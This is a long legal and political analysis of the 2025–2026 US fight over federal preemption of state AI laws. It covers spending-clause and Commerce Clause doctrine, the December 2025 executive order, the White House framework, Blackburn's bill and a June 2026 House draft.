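In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld five per cent of highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. It said that conditions on federal money must serve the general welfare, be unambiguous, relate to the purpose of the money and not require a state to do anything unconstitutional. The Court also said that financial pressure could become compulsion, and in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) it found for the first time that Congress had gone that far. Congress had told states to extend Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes,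 or risk losing all their existing Medicaid money. Chief Justice John Roberts called this "a gun to the head". He noted that the states stood to lose more than ten per cent of their budgets, while South Dakota had risked less than half of one per cent.

Whether the broadband condition was coercive depends partly on how much money a state could lose. The $500 million of new money averaged $10 million per state, and no court would find the loss of that sum coercive. If the condition applied to the whole programme of about $42 billion, as the Center for American Progress thought one draft probably did, the average was about $850 million.

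Even the larger figure looks small beside Medicaid funding. California's share was about 0.6 per cent of one year's state budget, close to the proportion South Dakota had risked. The proportion would have been higher in small rural states, but BEAD was a one-off grant, while Medicaid money arrives every year. If Bullock and Arnold read the clawback clause correctly, a state could also have protected its old broadband money by declining the new. Under the Medicaid law, a state that refused the new programme risked losing its old money. *Algorithmic Supremacy*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, reads *NFIB* as forbidding funding conditions on AI policy where states lack a real choice, but on these facts most states probably had one.

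*Dole* requires funding conditions to be clear, which would have given a state a better argument. A governor deciding whether to accept $10 million needed to know whether she was also putting $850 million at risk, and specialists who had studied the drafts disagreed about that. A court could have resolved the ambiguity by reading the clause narrowly, without striking down the whole condition. A state might also have argued that laws on cloned voices have little to do with laying cable, a weaker connection than the one in *Dole* between highway money and drunk driving. But the Supreme Court has never struck down a funding condition for being unrelated to its programme.

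### The constitutional case for preemption

Conservatives who favoured preemption also had a constitutional argument, which begins with the Articles of Confederation. Under the Articles, Congress could not regulate trade between the states, and the states used trade rules against one another. The National Law Review's *Preempting Fragmentation* (2025) quotes James Madison's complaint to Thomas Jefferson that when Massachusetts retaliated against British trade policy, Connecticut declared its ports free. New York charged fees on vessels passing through its waters. The framers wrote the Commerce Clause in response to such disputes.

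Baker and Depp (2025), in *A Federal AI Moratorium Is the America-First Policy the Constitution Requires*, see the same danger in state AI laws. They write for the Committee for Justice, a conservative legal group. They argue that AI is inherently interstate because a single use of an AI system can involve users, developers, data centres and power supplies in several states. They accept that police powers let a state punish conduct that causes local harm, such as fraud, but think a state exceeds those powers when it regulates the technology itself.

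They also object that Americans outside California would live under California's AI laws without being able to vote for the legislators who wrote them. Frazier (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, argued to a House subcommittee that the Constitution makes the states equal, so a large economy gives California no more authority over Ohioans than Delaware has. A developer can't afford fifty separate training runs for its most advanced model, so if California's rules change how the developer trains it, everyone else gets the changed model too.

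Frazier had to explain why state AI laws differ from the law in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Supreme Court upheld that law, a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. Frazier said a farmer can still sell the same pork elsewhere. "Whereas a pig is a pig", he told the subcommittee, a model trained under one state's rules will differ from a model trained under another's.

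This history is good evidence that Congress *may* set national rules for AI. Baker and Depp also contend that the state laws already violate the Commerce Clause, but that is hard to sustain after *Ross*. Gorsuch, who wrote the opinion, refused to strike down a law merely because it has large effects in other states. The Court asks first whether a state is favouring its own businesses over outsiders, as the states did under the Articles. Tennessee's ELVIS Act does not, since it treats a Nashville software company and a Californian one alike. Gorsuch also noted that pork producers had asked Congress to override California's law and it had not. Until Congress acts, states may generally regulate under their police powers, as a blog essay for the Harvard Law Review explains, and the president cannot preempt their laws on his own authority, a limit that bears on the December order.

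Frazier's argument is narrower, and it works for laws on how models are developed. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm from their models. They could not have taken those precautions for Californians alone. The James Madison Institute called the bill "one state dictating terms to 49 others". But most of the laws that Davis wanted to keep regulate what a company does with a finished model. A company can have its chatbot remind users in Maine that it is a machine and leave out the reminder in Ohio. Frazier himself would have Congress regulate the development of frontier models and let the states regulate their use. That rule would have left most state laws on chatbots, deepfakes and cloned voices in place.

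### The federalist answer

Defenders of state authority reply that a national ban also subjects people to rules their own legislature did not choose. Tennesseans can't vote in California, but they elected the legislators who passed the ELVIS Act, which a ban would also override. They would have a say in the ban through their members of Congress, though voters in the other states could outweigh them.

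Opponents of preemption also value variety among state laws. The Heritage Foundation's *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy* defends the old idea of states as laboratories, where each can try a rule and the others can see what happens. Just Security adds that an industry finds it harder to capture fifty legislatures than one Congress. It also argues that even SB 1047 was useful, because the prospect of a real law drew open opposition from companies that had told Congress they supported oversight. State experiments are valuable while nobody knows which rules work, but less so where one state's experiment changes the product for everyone. That is why a division between the development and the use of AI also suits much of the federalist case.

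Part of *Murphy* resembles Davis's reasoning. Quoting an earlier case, Alito wrote that the Constitution divides authority between the federal and state governments "for the protection of individuals", not for the benefit of the states themselves. Davis likewise defends state laws because they help children and musicians. But *Murphy* uses that purpose to limit how Congress may act, and does not require Congress to protect anyone before it preempts state laws.

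### What no court has decided

Under existing doctrine, Congress can override state rules for AI products sold nationally, at least when it replaces those rules with federal duties or rights for companies. The June 2026 House draft imposes duties on large developers, so it would be much harder to challenge under *Murphy* than the 2025 ban.

No court has ruled on a bare ban on state AI laws, because the moratorium never became law. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a preemption clause is valid without accompanying federal regulation. According to Joondeph (2025), in *Congress's Authority to Regulate State and Local Taxation*, the Court has not even settled whether Congress may control how states tax, although nearly everyone assumes it may. A state challenging a bare ban would have a respectable case but would probably lose.

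If a court struck down the moratorium, Congress could pass the ban again as an express immunity for AI companies. Riggs suggests that Congress could avoid the objection by making everyone immune from civil liability under state AI laws, and Just Security agrees that an explicit federal right can support preemption. An immunity law would be on firmer constitutional ground than the moratorium, and Davis's phrase "AI amnesty" would describe it even better.

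## From the defence bill to the 2026 bills: Davis's terms and the tech right's answer

### A second defeat in Congress

Republican leaders tried again within five months of the Senate vote. In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said he might add a ban on state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, the bill that sets military policy. Congress passes that bill every year, so members attach unrelated measures that would struggle to pass on their own. Trump endorsed the plan a day later, according to NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts*, and The Daily Signal reported that Cruz was working on it with Scalise.

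The June moratorium had needed only Republican votes, but the defence bill needed Democrats too. Nguyen noted in *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks* that members of both parties on the armed services committees would have had to agree on the wording. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called the plan "a poison pill" and promised to block it. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, said that putting it in the defence bill was "an insult to voters". A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, found that adults opposed the idea by three to one. By early December negotiators had left the plan out of the bill.

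Davis told Bannon's audience that the Article III Project and War Room had helped stop this attempt as well as the first. He probably deserves less credit for this one, because Democrats could have blocked the measure without him.

### Davis's terms

In the same War Room appearance in December, Davis said the companies' original goal had been "total amnesty—no federal regulation, no accountability". He said any federal law had to deal with the four Cs, meaning children, creators, conservatives and communities. Otherwise, he said, "there is no path to federal preemption. We'll stop it again," as South Shore Press reported.

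*Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) credits Davis with coining the phrase. It works better as a slogan than as a legal test, because almost any bill could claim to "address" children. Davis was more specific in the 2026 Article III Project statement praising Blackburn's bill. He singled out regular audits of technology companies for bias against conservatives, and a rule that companies get creators' "affirmative consent" before using their work to develop AI models. He also listed communities, but didn't say what they needed.

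Davis also compared the moment to the passage of Section 230, which he blames for creating unaccountable technology monopolies. Congress passed it in 1996, when the online industry was young. The law shielded platforms, barred states from imposing liability inconsistent with that shield, and imposed few duties in return. Davis fears that a ban on state AI laws would likewise let companies grow rich under a legal gap and then lobby to keep it.

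The comparison is imperfect, since Section 230 concerns other people's speech and a chatbot's answers come from the company's own product. But it gives good reason to doubt that Congress would fill the gap later. Section 230 is still in force after thirty years, and Lennett reported that at a March 2026 hearing, senators from both parties seemed hesitant to repeal it.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute draws the opposite lesson from the same decade. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, he told a House subcommittee in 2025 that federal policies on online commerce and speech in the late 1990s gave markets uniformity and certainty and encouraged the spread of new information technologies. Both accounts could be true, because the rules that let the industry grow quickly may also have left it with too little responsibility for harm. The two sides disagree about which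 of these effects Congress should worry about repeating.

### The patchwork and the Democratic states

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the tech right's main argument while Congress was considering the defence bill: "A 50-state patchwork is a startup killer. Federal AI legislation is essential." David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, made the same case to Bloomberg TV in December. He described "50 different states running in 50 different directions", which he thought would be especially hard for small companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025).

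Davis could accept both of Andreessen's sentences, because he too says he wants federal legislation. They disagree over what it should contain. There is also some evidence that states were not all taking different approaches. That same week, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York proposed replacing the text of her state's AI safety bill with language almost identical to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025). The New York bill was aimed at some of the largest AI companies, so a start-up had little to fear from it. A small firm that sells hiring software in several states has a better claim to be harmed by a patchwork of state laws.

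But New York's borrowing from California lends support to another of the tech right's arguments, that Democratic states would end up setting national policy. Sacks made this argument to conservatives in a post on 8 December, writing that Republican states could try to protect them from biased AI, but with limited effect when "Blue States like California have the most market power" (MRC Free Speech America, 2025). Thierer pointed out that Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, had asked Congress to preempt laws like the one his state passed in 2024. Frazier, who had argued from the way developers train models that one state should not be able to change a model for everyone, warned the same subcommittee about "parochial, unneighborly state laws".

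Davis conceded part of this, acknowledging the industry's concern that some state laws may mandate algorithmic bias. Conservatives usually mean laws like Colorado's, which tries to prevent AI systems from disadvantaging protected groups in decisions such as hiring. Critics say developers will skew results to comply. But his concession supports overriding only that kind of law, not, for example, one that requires a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine.

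Sacks also chose an example that helps Davis. He blamed "ideological meddling" of the Colorado sort for "black George Washington", the images in which Google's Gemini model showed historical figures as ethnically diverse. Gemini produced them in February 2024, about three months before Colorado passed its law, and no state had told Google to make that choice. If conservatives need protection from such decisions, removing state laws will not provide it, and they need rules that bind the companies.

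On the other Cs, Sacks gave assurances that states could still regulate child safety and local AI infrastructure, and that copyright would stay under federal law. That last assurance offered creators nothing new, since copyright was already federal. Even so, Sacks, the president's adviser, was answering objections under Davis's headings within days of negotiators leaving the ban out of the defence bill. This supports Davis's claim that the four Cs had become "the political frame".

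### What the December order does

Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and, until Congress passes one, tells federal officials to act against state laws in several ways:

- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
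- **A list of targets.** The Commerce Department must identify "onerous" state laws, including any that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.
- **Money.** States with laws on that list lose access to BEAD funds left over for purposes other than building networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Other agencies must consider whether they can attach similar conditions to their discretionary grants.
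- **Agency action.** The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. The Federal Trade Commission must explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws.
- **A bill.** White House advisers must draft a legislative recommendation for Congress.

None of this cancels a state law. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, not to an order telling officials what to do. If a company in Maine had stopped disclosing the day after the signing that its chatbot was a machine, Maine could still have taken it to court. The law firm Mintz (2025) therefore advised businesses to keep complying with state requirements. To overturn Maine's law, the task force would have to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law, and a Commerce Clause challenge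 is difficult after the Supreme Court's pork decision. The communications commission could preempt state laws only with authority that Congress has already given it.

The trade commission's theory is the most inventive. It holds that if a state forces a developer to make a truthful model give false answers, the developer deceives its customers, which federal law forbids. The company could not obey both laws, so the federal law would override the state's under the doctrine of impossibility preemption. But the argument depends on a state law requiring falsehood, and the order says only that Colorado's "may" do so. An employer could stop its software from marking down women's applications without telling anyone anything false. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), thought states would certainly challenge any concrete step the administration took.

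The exemptions are narrower than many summaries suggested. The order exempts state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI only from the recommendation to Congress. Nothing in it stops the task force from suing over a child safety law. Lennett reported that in February 2026 the administration wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's senate to oppose a bill that would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans. The exemptions do not mention creators or conservatives, although the order says that the eventual federal framework should respect copyright and prevent censorship.

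Accounts conflict on how Davis received the order. The Trichordist, an artists' rights blog, wrote that he and Bannon "blasted" it for gutting state powers and failing creators. Bannon was certainly hostile, telling Axios that Sacks "completely misleads the President on preemption". But in his December remarks, Davis said the current federal effort rejected total amnesty and that he was negotiating with Sacks and the rest of Trump's AI team. By April 2026 he was praising the order for setting national policy.

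The most likely explanation is that there were two versions of the order. A draft leaked in November would have given Sacks great influence over AI policy, and War Room spent early December campaigning against it. Mintz noted that the White House revised the text before Trump signed it. Axios reported that conservative populists failed to get either of their own two drafts adopted. The final order did, however, say that a federal framework must protect children and communities, prevent censorship and respect copyright. Davis could have opposed the draft and accepted the signed order. He may still have made some criticisms in December, but his later praise makes it hard to count him among the order's opponents.

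### The White House framework

The White House's recommendation to Congress, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came on 20 March 2026. It asks for age checks on AI services that minors are likely to use, features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm, and protection for households against electricity price rises caused by data centres. It opposes creating a new federal body to regulate AI.

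In return, it would have Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States could not regulate how companies develop AI, unduly burden people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it, or punish developers when a third party breaks the law using their models. States would keep their zoning powers, control over their own use of AI, and their police powers to enforce generally applicable laws.

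"Undue burden" was also the test in the Blackburn–Cruz compromise, and Just Security observed that neither it nor "generally applicable" has any history in preemption statutes. "Generally applicable" is hard to apply to child-safety laws. The framework counts "particular laws to protect children" among the generally applicable laws that it spares. A state law requiring chatbots to remind teenagers every hour that they are talking to a machine is a particular law to protect children, but it is not generally applicable, since it covers only AI. Elsewhere the framework promises to spare only "generally applicable laws protecting children", which would leave the reminder law open to preemption. The December order had made a broader promise, telling the framework's drafters not to propose preempting state *AI* laws on child safety.

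The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, saw the framework as the product of a new consensus that there should be "no federal AI preemption without a corresponding national framework". Davis had taken that position the previous summer. But the think tank's paper *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) lists the four Cs as child safety, communities, creators and *censorship*, while Davis's list has conservatives instead of censorship. The framework follows the think tank's version. It would stop the government from pressing AI companies to alter content, but would do nothing about a company that chose to disfavour conservatives. Its rule on third parties also looks much like the Section 230 shield that Davis had warned against.

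### Blackburn's bill and Davis's endorsement

Blackburn had published her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, two days earlier. She had been working on it with the White House, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026). The bill is organised around the four Cs and would require much more of companies than the framework does.

Under Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill, developers would owe users a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. Federal and state attorneys general, and private individuals, could sue developers over defective systems, according to her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The bill would end Section 230, bar minors from using AI companions, and require outside audits of companies for discrimination based on political affiliation. It would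 also declare that training AI on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use, and let creators use subpoenas to find out whether a developer had used their work.

Blackburn's bill would override fewer state laws than the phrase "one federal rulebook" implies. Her December 2025 summary identified two groups of laws it would preempt. According to the National Law Review, the bill would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk and "largely" preempt those on digital replicas, which imitate a person's voice or appearance. It would leave generally applicable law alone, including judge-made common law. The March draft also preempts some state AI rules but expressly lets states give greater protection, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg noted in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Where that permission applies, the federal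 rule sets a minimum and displaces very little state law.

California's SB 53 and New York's safety law are the obvious candidates for preemption in the catastrophic-risk group, and Tennessee's ELVIS Act in the replica group. Blackburn was therefore proposing to displace much of a law from her own state that she had feared the moratorium would destroy. Unlike the moratorium, though, her bill would put a federal right in its place. The Nashville singer whose voice turned up in a fake duet could use that right in every state to sue the person who released it. The replacement is less clear for catastrophic risk. The Energy Department would test advanced systems for dangers such as loss of control, and developers would owe their general duty of care, but neither is the same as a state's requirement that a company publish a safety plan.

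Davis endorsed the bill without reservation. In a statement published on 22 April in the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026), he called it "a major MAGA victory" that would protect the four Cs and make sure artists "get paid and protected". He also praised Trump's order for setting out to "end the 50-state patchwork" and to "preempt unlawful state overreach". In June 2025 he had presented state laws mainly as protection for the people they covered, but he was now describing some of them in the words of Andreessen and Sacks.

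Cochrane, who had attacked the moratorium while at Heritage and was then at the Institute for Family Studies, also backed the bill. So did the Authors Guild, the recording industry's trade association and parents who had lost children to online harms. These groups had wanted protection, whether state or federal, and a federal bill with strong duties gave most of them more than the states had.

Davis also claimed that the bill delivered "exactly what President Trump directed", which is hard to reconcile with the framework. The White House said it believes that training on copyrighted material is lawful and told Congress to leave the question to the courts, while Blackburn's bill would settle it in the creators' favour. The framework warns against "open-ended liability", but the bill would let private individuals sue. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*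 listed copyright, liability and preemption as the points on which the two differ, and these matter most to Davis's bargain.

The obvious deregulatory objection is that the bill puts regulation ahead of preemption. The National Law Review noted the gap between its deregulatory purpose and its "actual regulatory density". An investor who wanted relief from state rules would get a national duty of care, new lawsuits and compulsory audits, with many state laws still in force. Davis would presumably answer that investors must accept these terms in exchange for preemption. The audits are a weaker part of his case. The National Law Review questioned whether a later administration could use them for its own political ends, and a conservative who worries about Colorado's bias rules should worry about that too.

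Congress could also undo Davis's bargain. In February 2026 a House committee advanced a package of children's online safety bills. The committee's Republicans had removed the central duty of care from Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act and expanded the language preempting state law. If the House did the same to her AI bill, the bill might keep its preemption but lose the protections that had persuaded Davis. Some Republicans objected to the whole approach. In March more than fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" by federal interference with state AI laws.

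### The June draft and the end of 2026

Sacks said in late March that Congress could pass a bipartisan AI law within months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026). On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the 269-page House draft that pairs duties for large developers with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that it would make the most powerful AI laboratories open up their models. Two more members from each party joined the release, although the preemption clause had already brought Trahan significant criticism, Mollenkamp wrote for CQ Roll Call.

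The draft doesn't fit Davis's terms well. It deals mainly with model safety and AI's effect on jobs. Addressing jobs might count as protecting communities, but neither subject does much for musicians or for conservatives who think chatbots are biased against them. But the draft takes less power from the states, because a freeze on laws about *developing* AI would mostly leave alone state laws that require chatbot disclosures or ban cloned voices. Someone who cares about the four Cs might reasonably prefer a narrow federal bill that keeps those state laws to a broad one that promises to replace them.

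The Washington Legal Foundation concluded that month that preempting state AI laws would take bipartisan compromise, even with the president, Congress and the courts all involved. Congress had not preempted those laws by late November. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argued that unless Congress acts, states have a political opening, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens. A new Congress meets in January 2027, and members will have to reintroduce any bill the present one has not passed.
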